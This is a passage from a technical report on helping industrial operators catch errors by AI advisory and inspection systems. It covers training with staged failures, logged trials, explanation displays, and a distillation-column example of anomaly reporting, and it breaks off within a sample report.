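This is a proof about an idealised supervisor, not an observation of real ones. Still, it weakens the common assumption that overrides show a dislike of machines. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) points out that people may keep overruling a good system because their work never shows them the evidence in its favour.

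### Updates make experience obsolete

Retraining can make an operator's knowledge of a system's weak spots out of date. An operator might learn over two years that an advisory system handles one feed badly. When the vendor retrains the model, that weakness may disappear, move to another feed or stay where it was, but the screen looks the same. If the operator keeps rejecting advice on the old feed, they may now be rejecting good advice, while trusting the system somewhere it has become worse.

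*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) suggests that people are slow to adjust their beliefs about an AI's accuracy. In the experiment, 240 participants worked with one simulated AI that was 30% accurate on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. They saw the correct answer after each of the ten trials in a task. Participants who estimated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although the tasks had little in common. Within a task, their estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

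Moving to a new version of a model differs from moving to a new task. Two versions of a reflux model share most of their behaviour, so operators can reasonably carry over some of what they learned from the old one, but they may give that experience too much weight. If an operator has seen one failure in 1,000 uses of the old version, and then sees two in 100 uses of the new one, the combined failure rate is only about 0.3%, even though the new version fails in 2% of uses. The participants in the experiment also had immediate and complete feedback, which hardly any operator has.

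### Training with failures

A plant can stage failures that are too rare for operators to learn from at work. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this on engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and a graph of recent readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks.

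All participants first learned to find faults by hand, and all were warned that the aid could fail. In training with the aid, it handled all ten faults correctly for half the participants and missed two of the ten for the other half. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

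Of those who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to catch the first miss in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. With 23 people in the analysis, these figures correspond to roughly 8 out of 10 and 2 out of 11, but the difference is statistically significant. The group that had experienced misses also looked at more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

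By the second miss, the groups were almost equal, at 22% and 18%. The untrained group had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training, but in a plant that first miss could ruin a batch or injure someone.

The training did not help participants catch the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% ordered the wrong repair, and the share was about the same in both groups. On the earlier, correct diagnoses, both groups had looked at about 60% of the readings needed for verification. A 2006 experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe found the reverse pattern. Its participants met wrong diagnoses in training and afterwards checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

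Operators need to practise each kind of failure separately. On a distillation column, for example, a simulator session on a missed alarm would do little to prepare them for a system that recommends a plausible but wrong reflux ratio. To prepare them for that, a session should include a sensor that reads slightly low and a recommended ratio that falls gradually over several hours.

The evidence is limited. The participants were students, and they were tested on the same day as the training, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in either novices or experts. The two results are compatible, since the trained participants overlooked the aid's misses less often but still overlooked some. Staged failures also give a false idea of frequency. An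 aid that misses 2 faults in 10 in training may miss 2 in 1,000 at work, so trainers should explain that the exercise shows what a failure looks like, not how often to expect one.

### Statements of the operating range

A plant can also tell operators in writing where the system works. The nearest experiment, from medicine, gives this modest support. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Some participants first saw examples of confident and unconfident assessments. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could greatly change the AI's answer.

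This group differed from people who saw no examples in how well their judgements of individual cases matched the AI's real performance, but only in about half of the analyses. Their general trust in the system did not differ reliably once the researchers accounted for people's existing attitudes. Neither positive nor negative examples made much difference without the warning about small changes. The set of cases that people happened to see explained about 30% of the variation in how well their judgements of individual cases matched the AI's performance, while the introductory information explained about 3%.

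Practice didn't improve the participants' calibration over the 15 cases either. This isn't very surprising, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so the participants gained experience without feedback, as an inspector does with parts that pass. The participants were also lay people giving ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained operator would act on such a warning.

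The wording of a statement probably matters. "The system is wrong in about 2% of cases" doesn't tell an operator what to do, and its effect may fade with time. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people decide whether to check an AI, assumes that people give a stated error rate less weight if their experience never confirms it. Suppose an operator gives the 2% figure as much weight as 50 observations of their own, one of them a failure. After 300 correct results, their estimate falls to one in 350, or about 0.3%. The example shows how this could happen when failures are rare, but experiments still have to test the assumption.

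A more useful statement lists conditions that the operator can check at the panel. For the reflux adviser, it might read: "Use only with feed from tanks 1 and 2, at 60 to 100% of the design rate, and when the two upper thermometers are 1.5 to 2.5°C apart. After work on any of the model's sensors, set the reflux by hand until an instrument technician has compared the readings." An operator can apply this without knowing how the model works or how often it fails.

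### Checks against independent instruments

The operators in the column example had almost everything they needed to suspect the advice except a few pieces of background knowledge:

- The model depends heavily on the temperature near the top of the column.
- A technician refitted that sensor during the shutdown.
- The thermometer two trays down normally reads about 2°C higher.
- With the same feed, less reflux should make the top of the column warmer.

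Suppose the lower thermometer normally shows 70.0°C when the top one shows 68.0°C, a gap of 2.0°C. On the first shift after the shutdown, the screen showed 70.0 and 66.5, a gap of 3.5°C. By the fourth day, both trays had warmed by 1.5°C and the screen showed 71.5 and 68.0. The top reading looked normal again, but the gap was still 3.5°C. An operator who knew the usual gap could have caught the error before the model reduced the reflux. The written statement above would have ruled out the advice on the first shift.

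The other clues were weaker. By the fourth day the top temperature on the screen was the same as before the shutdown, although the reflux had fallen from 3.0 to 2.8, which does not fit the physics. The daily purity results had fallen four times in a row counting from a normal 99.8%, or three times counting from the first sample of 99.7%. Four random results will be in strictly descending order one time in 24, so that pattern alone would cause a false suspicion about once a month. Together with the gap between the thermometers, the pattern should have prompted a call to the instrument technician.

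A check is independent only if it doesn't use the suspect instrument. A second model that reads the same top sensor would have matched the first model's output. The laboratory sample shares no instruments with the model, but it arrives once a day.

Bahner and colleagues found that participants who rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier, correct ones, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. This is a correlation, and more careful people may also be better at diagnosis. A fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading that could have proved the advice wrong. A cross-check therefore needs a stated limit and response, such as rejecting the advice when the gap between instruments leaves its normal range. If operators are only told to compare the instruments, they must decide under time pressure whether a gap of 3.5°C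 is abnormal.

### Trial periods in which nobody follows the advice

In a logged trial, the software records what it would have recommended while operators run the process as before. The theoretical case for such trials is strong. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a supervisor who sees the outcome of every case, whatever the decision, eventually learns whether the machine is better. In their model, the supervisor can even learn this by drawing conclusions from the unverified cases, for instance from how often the machine flags pumps that the inspector thinks are sound. An inspector is unlikely to do that calculation mentally, but an engineer can do it from the log.

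A logged trial suits inspection best. If workers examine every part during the trial, they can use the log to find both the false alarms and the missed defects. In predictive maintenance, testing a warning this way means letting the machine keep running, which is acceptable for a spare fan but not for a pump that handles toxic liquid. It is safer to replace the bearing after a warning and examine the old one.

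When an adviser recommends settings, the log records that it would have chosen a reflux ratio of 2.8 when the operator chose 3.0, but not what purity 2.8 would have produced. At ENEOS, operators spent six months typing in the recommendations they accepted, which showed the results of those moves but not of the ones they rejected. This is selective feedback again, though engineers can test some of the rejected moves on a simulator.

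By the earlier formula, a plant needs about 3,000 independent recommendations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The reflux adviser produces that many in 31 days, but recommendations made minutes apart are far from independent, and a month in summer is weak evidence of how it will perform in winter. A trial should therefore run until it has covered the feeds, seasons and production rates in the written operating range, however many recommendations that takes.

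After the trial, a plant can keep giving workers feedback by sending marked defective parts through the inspection station. If the camera misses 5% of defects, workers have a 64% chance of seeing at least one miss in 20 such parts. Without them, an inspector may see a miss only once in 40 shifts, as in the earlier inspection example.

### Briefings after an update

The case for briefing operators after an update rests mainly on inference. Results from Biswas and colleagues suggest that people will carry old beliefs over to a new version and correct them slowly unless something prompts them to reconsider, but the researchers tested neither new versions nor briefings.

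Operators need to know where an updated model's advice will differ, so release notes that mention only "improved accuracy" won't help much. Engineers can find the differences by running both versions on last month's data, which for the reflux adviser means about 2,900 pairs of recommendations. The briefing can then show the 20 largest differences, with the feed and readings at the time, and experienced operators can say which version they would have followed. The briefing should also cover which known weak spots the update was meant to fix, whether anyone has tested the fix, and which parts of the operating range have changed. If the screen shows the version number and the date of the last change, night-shift operators who missed the briefing can still see that the model is new.

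## Whether explanations and confidence displays help operators catch errors

Operators can learn in advance where a system is weak from a briefing or a written operating range. A display beside the output can add information about the current case, such as the model's confidence, which part of a picture influenced the result, or whether the input is unlike the training data. In experiments, these displays have helped a great deal on some tasks, but the average benefit is small, and a misplaced highlight can make people miss faults they would otherwise have found.

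### What the displays show and how they mislead

**Confidence scores.** A classifier usually computes a number for each possible answer and converts the numbers into percentages that add up to 100. With two answers, the formula is:

confidence in "pass" = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the model's numbers for "pass" and "fail". If a photograph of a glove produces a = 5 and b = 1, the screen shows 98% confidence in "pass". The two percentages must add up to 100, so nothing is left for "neither". Engineers can test the percentages on familiar pictures by checking that about 95% of the answers with 95% confidence are right, but this doesn't show whether they are accurate on unfamiliar ones.

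A heatmap colours the parts of a picture that matter most to the result, but what the colours mean depends on the method. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) used two kinds. On circuit boards, the colours showed how far each pixel differed from pictures of faultless boards. On chest X-rays, they showed which regions most influenced a neural network's answer. Different methods can also produce different heatmaps for the same model. On eight X-rays, the study's heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.92 with those from one alternative method and 0.63 with those from another.

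**Lists of influential variables.** For sensor data, a common method called SHAP estimates how much each reading moved the output away from its typical value. It adds the current readings one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one causes. Suppose the reflux adviser in the column example used only two inputs and recommended 2.94 on the first day after the shutdown:

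| Current readings in use | Recommended reflux ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither (typical values) | 3.00 |
| Top temperature only | 2.92 |
| Feed rate only | 3.04 |
| Both | 2.94 |

The top temperature lowers the output by 0.08 if it comes first and by 0.10 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, −0.09. The feed rate contributes +0.03. The list correctly identifies the top temperature as the main reason for the advice, but it doesn't show that the sensor reads 1.5°C low.

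The list also describes the model, which may differ from the process. Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, tested several such methods on a simulated electric arc furnace, for which they knew the true effect of each variable. The explanations were more accurate when the model matched the process more closely. An operator is therefore most likely to get a misleading explanation from a poor model.

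For out-of-range warnings, software estimates whether an input lies outside the training data. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) combines different methods of doing this for turbines that have no emissions measurements to check against. One is to train several models on the same data and compare their answers, which tend to diverge on unfamiliar inputs. Another is to measure how far the input lies from the training examples.

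Whether a warning catches an anomaly can depend on how it measures distance from the training data. In the column example, the readings of 66.5°C and 70.0°C after the shutdown might each be common in the training data, so a warning that checks each sensor separately would not go off. A warning that checks combinations of readings would catch the abnormal gap between them. If the gap's standard deviation is normally 0.25°C, the gap after the shutdown was six standard deviations from its usual value. *ASAT* (2025) notes that even good detectors often classify unfamiliar inputs as familiar, and an operator may take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

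### The Siemens experiment

The best evidence from a factory comes from a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, where Senoner and colleagues ran an experiment in the summer of 2021. Workers judged 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing or wrong component. They had 35 minutes, about ten seconds per picture, and could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one.

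Every worker also saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100. The score measured how similar the picture was to pictures of faultless boards, not the probability that the board was sound. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but did not tell them how accurate it was. A random half of the workers also saw a heatmap of the suspected defects. Both groups saw the same scores.

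Of the 56 workers who took part, six ran out of time and two approved every board. The other 48, with an average of almost 14 years' experience, made 9,600 judgements. The main measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of sound boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

Balanced accuracy prevents a worker who approves every board from getting a good score. Such a worker would judge 86% of the boards correctly but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

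The same paper reports an online experiment from 2024 in which 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. The results of the two experiments differ in an important way:

| Average result | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
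| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with and without heatmaps both took about five seconds per board. The improvement did not depend on experience with the product, since people recruited online gained 6.3 points on the same task.

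The figure for overruled predictions rests on very few pictures. Senoner and colleagues report that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. The 22 workers without heatmaps had 110 chances to overrule a wrong prediction and missed 15 of them. The 26 workers with heatmaps had 130 chances and missed four. The difference is statistically significant, but a different five errors might have been harder to spot.

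Most of the improvement came from workers overruling fewer correct predictions. Without a heatmap, workers overruled an average of about 13 of the AI's 195 correct predictions and accepted 0.7 of its five wrong ones. With a heatmap, they overruled about three and accepted 0.15. Workers without heatmaps would have done better by always following the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on its own.

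Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more correct predictions, but they overruled fewer wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues report the drop in overruling without a significance test, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the heatmaps made the radiologists more inclined to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Their balanced accuracy still rose, because the AI classified 45 of the 50 X-rays correctly. A plant that measures only overall accuracy could therefore conclude that a display works even if its operators have become worse at catching the system's errors.

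### When the highlight is in the wrong place

A system can reach the right verdict and still highlight the wrong spot. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested how people respond to this in a simulated chocolate factory. Each picture showed a mould with 81 chocolate bars, and participants had five seconds to decide whether one was faulty. A message gave the AI's verdict before each picture. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

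The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its mistakes. It was fully correct in 70% of trials. In the rest, it missed a fault, raised a false alarm or correctly reported a fault but put the box around a sound bar, each in 10% of trials. There were two experiments, each with 30 people from a university's participant pool. The second used only fractures, the hardest fault to see, and gave these error rates:

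| What the AI did | Participants' errors without boxes | Participants' errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a fault and boxed it | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a fault but boxed a sound bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Raised a false alarm | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly passed the mould | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Over all trials, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and saved more than a second per picture. However, when the box was in the wrong place, participants missed over half of the faults. The first experiment, which used easier faults, showed the same pattern, and misplaced boxes raised the error rate from 17.2% to 27.4%.

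Eye tracking showed how this happened. With a misplaced box, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds and looked at the real fault in 54% of trials, compared with 2.6 seconds and 75% when there was no box. Many apparently checked the box, found a sound bar and concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm. They would have been right if they had accepted its verdict of "faulty" without checking.

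These figures also give a rough idea of how accurate the boxes need to be. Among correctly reported faults, a correct box cut errors by 30.8 points and a misplaced one added 24.8. If people always behaved this way, boxes would reduce errors on average until about 55% were misplaced. But even if the boxes are usually right, when they are consistently misplaced on one kind of fracture, inspectors will miss more of those fractures than they would without any boxes.

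The participants did not know how often the boxes were wrong, and two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than on most production lines. Workers who have seen misplaced highlights in training might search further. Müller and colleagues suggest making users more aware of these limits, but add that participants may simply have been saving effort. In that case, telling workers to "check the whole mould" would help little unless the plant also gave them time to do it.

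### The average effect is small

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people given AI advice alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). An improvement of 0.09 would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. By the same measure, the heatmaps at Siemens improved balanced accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is far from typical.

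The effect was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias, falling from 0.28 in those with a high risk to 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The last figure is not statistically different from zero. The effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for explanations that showed influential features, such as heatmaps, 0.07 for those that showed similar examples, and −0.02 for those that showed what change in the input would have altered the answer.

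Haag suggests that the benefit of explanations depends on how well they suit the task, but too few studies reported the details needed to test this. The analysis measured the share of correct decisions, which can rise when people follow a good system more often, so it does not show how explanations affect the number of AI errors people catch.

Some comparison groups in Haag's analysis saw a confidence score, and explanations may add little beyond such a score. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations did not improve performance significantly more than confidence scores did.

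Explanations can also raise trust without improving decisions. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), participants judged whether software had aligned two medical images correctly. Their accuracy, weighted to reflect how often the AI errs in practice, was 55% without AI, 71% with AI, and 68% with both AI and explanations. They often missed the AI's errors, but they trusted the system more and found it more helpful when it gave explanations.

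Studies that only collect people's opinions of an explanation don't show whether it helps workers reject wrong outputs, which plant managers need to know. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) adds text from a language model to a circuit-board heatmap and measures perceived understanding and trust. The sample text ends by quoting the accuracy gains from the Siemens experiment, and that quote could raise trust in any heatmap, including one that highlights the wrong component. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026), workers rated written explanations of manufacturing models less consistently than developers did, and unexplained technical terms sometimes confused them. Those ratings can help designers improve the wording.

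### Few trials of out-of-range warnings

Researchers have studied heatmaps much more than out-of-range warnings. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar highlights, but trials of out-of-range warnings with industrial operators appear to be very rare. Recent work on these warnings is mostly about how to compute them. For example, *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (2026) tests a method for spotting likely errors on industrial defect images. The test shows how well the software works, but not how an inspector would respond to its warnings.

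Advice on how to respond therefore rests on reasoning. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends involving operators in development or training them to read uncertainty estimates, and otherwise having the software mark highly uncertain predictions as unreliable. Its advice to operators is to trigger a safety barrier when in doubt rather than wait. This caution makes sense for a possible hydrogen leak, where waiting could be disastrous, but a plant can't shut down its column every time a reflux recommendation is uncertain.

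Even a well-tuned warning will sometimes be false. If engineers set it to flag 1% of familiar inputs, an adviser that makes 32 recommendations a shift will produce about one false warning every three shifts. Operators can probably tolerate that if each warning means setting the reflux by hand for an hour. But if unfamiliar inputs make up much less than 1% of the total, most warnings will be false, as with the inspection alarms described earlier.

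Expert feedback can improve the detector. In *ASAT*, experts label inputs the system receives in use, and the software adjusts its scoring and threshold to keep the share of unfamiliar inputs it misses below a chosen limit, such as 5%. This works when the kind of unfamiliar input stays the same. The detector could still miss a new feed or a newly damaged sensor.

### When the operator can check

A display may help mainly when the operator can quickly check it against something independent of the model, which would help explain these mixed results. At Siemens, the defect was visible, and workers could compare the highlighted component with the reference picture in seconds. A radiologist may be unable to tell whether a highlighted shadow is a lesion, and has no picture of the same chest without one for comparison. The two experiments also used different models and heatmap methods, so they don't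 prove that ease of checking explains the difference in results.

The chocolate experiments fit this account, but they also show that a highlight can draw attention away from everything else while helping people judge the place it marks. Participants could check the boxed bar at a glance, so they dealt with false alarms faster and no less accurately than without boxes. Checking the other 80 bars took much longer, and they did it less thoroughly.

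In process control, operators often can't check a model's output by looking at the process. They can't see that a column's top is at 68.0°C rather than 66.5°C, and the number on the screen comes from the same sensor as the model's input. *Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors*, a review of AI in water treatment, proposes that operators use lists of influential variables to judge whether a prediction reflects the true state of the process or a measurement error. They can do this only if they have another reading to compare. Even then, they may not catch the error. Most participants in the spacecraft life support experiment had the readings to check a wrong diagnosis and still ordered the wrong repair.

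The way explanations are presented can also make them hard to use. According to the survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, factory-floor operators can rarely act on the output of methods such as SHAP. The experts who tested explanations in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) skipped the detailed breakdowns and went straight to the recommendation. They preferred rounded values and percentages, and one found the section on SHAP values unclear. In response, the developers put a one-sentence summary first and left out the raw values. These changes make the advice easier to use, but also easier to accept without checking. The summary should therefore include the comparison that could prove the advice wrong.

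For the reflux adviser, the screen might read: "Reduce reflux to 2.94 because the top temperature is low (66.5°C, usually 68.0°C). Check the top sensor first. The thermometer two trays down reads its usual 70.0°C, so the gap is 3.5°C instead of 1.5 to 2.5°C." No experiment has tested this wording. The message would also have to appear early, because by the fourth day the faulty sensor showed its usual 68.0°C again and might no longer have been at the top of a list of influential variables.

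Once engineers know which two readings to compare, the software can compare them and withhold the advice when the gap is abnormal. This is safer than relying on an operator to notice the gap, but it covers only the faults engineers have thought of. Operators can still contribute information the model doesn't have, such as that a technician refitted the top sensor just before the gap appeared.

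## What an anomaly report contains and how it is made

An operator may know that a technician refitted a sensor, but that information is useful only if it reaches someone who can test the sensor or correct the model. To report an anomaly, the operator first makes the process safe, then flags the event, then adds what the system could not have recorded.

### Making the process safe

The operator can take manual control, hand over to a conventional controller or stop the equipment. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes car-parts plants where a conventional controller runs alongside the learned system. If an operator overrides the learned system, the conventional controller takes over and production continues. The researchers all work for the vendor, Liveline Technologies.

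This kind of handover works when the model is at fault, but not when both controllers read the same faulty sensor, as they would have in the column example. Manual control would have been safer there, with the reflux ratio set back to 3.0, the value that gave good product before the shutdown. Stopping suits an inspection line better than a column, because shutting down and restarting a column is itself hazardous. The operator also has to deal with what the system has already let through, for example by holding back parts passed since the last good check.

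Making the process safe also destroys evidence, because once the reflux is back at 3.0, the temperatures change and so does the model's advice. The software should therefore save its readings when the operator rejects the advice or switches the system off.

### Why surprise is the right threshold

Operators should report when a system does something they did not expect, without first deciding whether it is a fault, because they often can't tell at the panel. For example, the ENEOS operators who phoned about strange valve moves could not have known that the moves were apparently sound.

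People who first judge whether an event deserves a report tend to leave most events unreported. Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004), in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, studied a Dutch chemical plant whose 200 employees filed about two near-miss reports a day, with a guarantee that nobody would be punished. They asked operators on one shift to keep confidential diaries of their own errors for 15 working days. The 21 who took part recorded 33 errors that they had corrected in time, and said they would have reported only three.

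For 25 of the others, the operators explained why. They mostly thought there was nothing to learn, the reporting system was not meant for such events, or the matter was closed because they had fixed it and no harm had followed. None mentioned fear or shame, although some managers had expected them to. Yet the operators rated the potential consequences as just as serious as those of the events people normally reported. The diaries covered human errors rather than anomalies, but an operator who rejects a strange recommendation and carries on can easily reason the same way.

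*Reporting and Investigating Near Misses* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2018) describes a New Jersey plant where operators had been unable to keep a reactor below its maximum temperature in six batches. Nobody investigated, because the reaction had not run away. In April 1998, the reaction ran away in a later batch, and the explosion injured nine people. The institute advises workers to report an event even if they are unsure whether it is a near miss.

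A low threshold produces more reports. If one recommendation in 200 surprises an operator, the reflux adviser will lead to about one report every two days. A plant with 50 such systems would receive 24 reports a day, which would take an engineer four hours at ten minutes each.

Operators who report only what surprises them can also miss a problem that develops through small changes, as happened in the column example. The plant should therefore add some fixed triggers for a report, such as a difference between two thermometer readings that is outside its normal range, a process outside its safe limits or the activation of any safety device.

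### Toyota's andon cord

Car factories have a well-tried way to call for help before anyone knows the cause of a problem. They use an andon, a signal board that shows where on a production line someone needs help. Toyota probably installed its first in the 1950s, on an engine machining line, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026). Workers pressed a button when they realised they would not finish a job in the time allowed. Toyota still counts a delay as an abnormality, along with poor quality and machine trouble.

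Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's own description of the modern system, and Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) adds timings from a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier:

1. Any worker on the line who notices an abnormality pulls a cord or presses a button.
2. A numbered lamp lights up, and the team leader goes to that station.
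3. The line keeps moving until the end of the current job, perhaps 5 to 30 seconds later.
4. If the leader and the worker solve the problem before then, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
5. If they don't, the line stops at a point where workers are between tasks, so nobody has to break off halfway through one. Only that segment stops, and small stocks of up to about ten minutes in total keep the others running for a while.

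Team leaders can respond within seconds only if they are free to do so. Takehiko Harada, a former Toyota manager, summed up the leader's job as "When it flashes, go." Harada warned against giving leaders routine production work and wanted them to spend quiet periods investigating earlier calls. Liker and Meier advise companies not to introduce the cord until they have this support.

In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. The Ford plant is very unlikely to have had only a thousandth as many problems. Ford had created a team leader role to answer the calls, but Liker recalled that its finance department threatened to abolish the role unless a comparison with a sister plant that lacked it showed its value. The comparison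 between Toyota and Ford can't separate the effect of staffing from that of mistrust between workers and managers, which the BBC blamed. The evidence for the cord comes from decades of use rather than controlled trials.

A chemical process has no break between jobs where it can stop, but an advisory system pauses between recommendations. If an operator pressed the button, the reflux adviser could hold its advice, and a process engineer would have 15 minutes to respond before the next recommendation was due. If nobody had resolved the problem by then, the adviser would stay off. Someone would have to be available to answer, even at night. Lean Blog describes hospitals that set up a "stop the line" scheme for patient safety but sent the calls to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

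### What the system should record

Existing report formats for industrial control systems leave out much of what an engineer needs to investigate a learned system. Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras (2025), in *Everyone Needs AIR*, reviewed standards for reporting cyberattacks on operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment. They found that the standards call for reports and preserved evidence but give little detail on what to record. The most specific was an American standard for power grids, which requires reports to include the functional impact, the method of attack and how far the attacker got.

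Vidal and colleagues propose a form with 25 fields in seven groups but have not yet checked it with practitioners. When they filled it in from published accounts of the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian power grid, 11 fields stayed empty. Several of the fields would suit an anomaly report, including a unique number, a timeline, who or what detected the event, and which other equipment depends on the affected part. In the column example, someone filling in that last field would be likely to ask whether the 72°C alarm also uses the top sensor. If it does, it will not sound until the true temperature reaches 73.5°C.

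The form has no field for the model's version, inputs, output or confidence, or for what the operator expected. It is also used only after an event passes a severity threshold, and a plausible but wrong reflux ratio might never reach that threshold.

Software can fill in most of the missing items without taking any of the operator's time:

| Recorded automatically | Reason |
|---|---|
| Time, on the same clock as other plant records | To match the event with laboratory samples, alarms and maintenance |
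| Model version | To test the model that gave the advice, not a later one |
| Inputs as the model received them | To rerun the model and look for a faulty reading |
| Output | To establish exactly what the operator saw |
| Confidence and out-of-range warnings | To find out whether the system gave any sign of trouble |
| Alarms, including silenced ones | To see how other safety layers responded and what else needed attention |
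| Equipment settings and control mode, before and after | To see whether the operator followed the advice and what happened next |

The model version matters because models can change often. In the plants that Gu and colleagues describe, the system retrains each product's models 3.2 times a quarter on average, and 78% of the retrained models pass their tests, which allows up to 2.5 new versions a quarter, or about one every five weeks. An engineer who opens a two-month-old report may be looking at a newer model than the one that gave the advice in it.

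The inputs should cover several days, not just the moment of the report. On the fourth day of the column example, a single snapshot would have shown a normal top temperature and an ordinary reflux ratio. A week of readings from 40 sensors, taken once a minute, is about 400,000 numbers and takes only a few megabytes to store.

### What only the operator can add

The operator should answer four questions:

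- **What did you expect?** The software has no record of this, and without it an engineer may see only a normal-looking output. An answer such as "the top should be warmer with less reflux" also gives the engineer something to test.
- **What did you see, hear or smell?** There may be no sensor for a rattling pump, a smell of solvent or a film of oil on a camera lens.
- **What did you do?** The log shows that the reflux changed but not why, and it may not show a valve that someone opened by hand.
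- **Has anyone recently worked on the equipment or changed the materials?** Maintenance records may sit in a separate database, and small jobs may not appear there at all.

Gu and colleagues' figures support asking the last question. Equipment or process changes triggered 68% of their retraining cycles, and a decline in performance triggered the other 32%. Their software routinely orders retraining after equipment or process changes, so the figures show how often the plant changes around its models but not whether those changes caused errors.

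Operators can also suggest a cause, but the form should keep it separate from what they observed. If an operator writes only "the adviser is broken", an engineer may test the model, find that it works as designed and close the case without checking the sensor.

### How long the form should be

Most of the evidence on form length comes from hospitals. In *Speak Up For Safety* (Kanaley, Sosa and Brown, 2022), a children's hospital in New York State offered staff a form with seven required fields as an alternative to one with 16. The median number of reports a month rose from 188 to 220, or 17%. The hospital had no comparison group, and the largest increase came when it was also training staff to report, so the shorter form may account for only part of the rise.

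Staff often name time as an obstacle to reporting. In *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting*, 45.1% of about 5,800 trainee doctors said that reporting took time, 32.5% did not know the criteria for it, and 6.3% feared punishment.

*Learning in radiation oncology* describes a radiotherapy department with a new incident reporting system, where time also remained the main complaint. Most perceived barriers to reporting declined between 2019 and 2021, but the share of staff who said that reporting took too long rose from 31% to 35%.

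A short form can also lose information. *Implementation of a novel TRIZ-based model*, a study of reporting in a healthcare centre, warns that faster reporting seems to make reports less reliable and accurate. In *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, some South African hospital staff said long forms discouraged reporting, while others complained of too little space to write.

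Automatic recording eases this conflict. Pressing the button should count as a complete report, and the operator can answer the four questions once the process is stable, preferably before the shift ends.

### A sample report

An operator on the distillation column might file this report on the fourth day after the restart.

**Recorded by the system**

- Report 0417, day 4, 14:32. Reflux adviser, version 4.2.
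- Recommended reflux ratio: 2.80. Confidence: 96%. No out-of-range warning.
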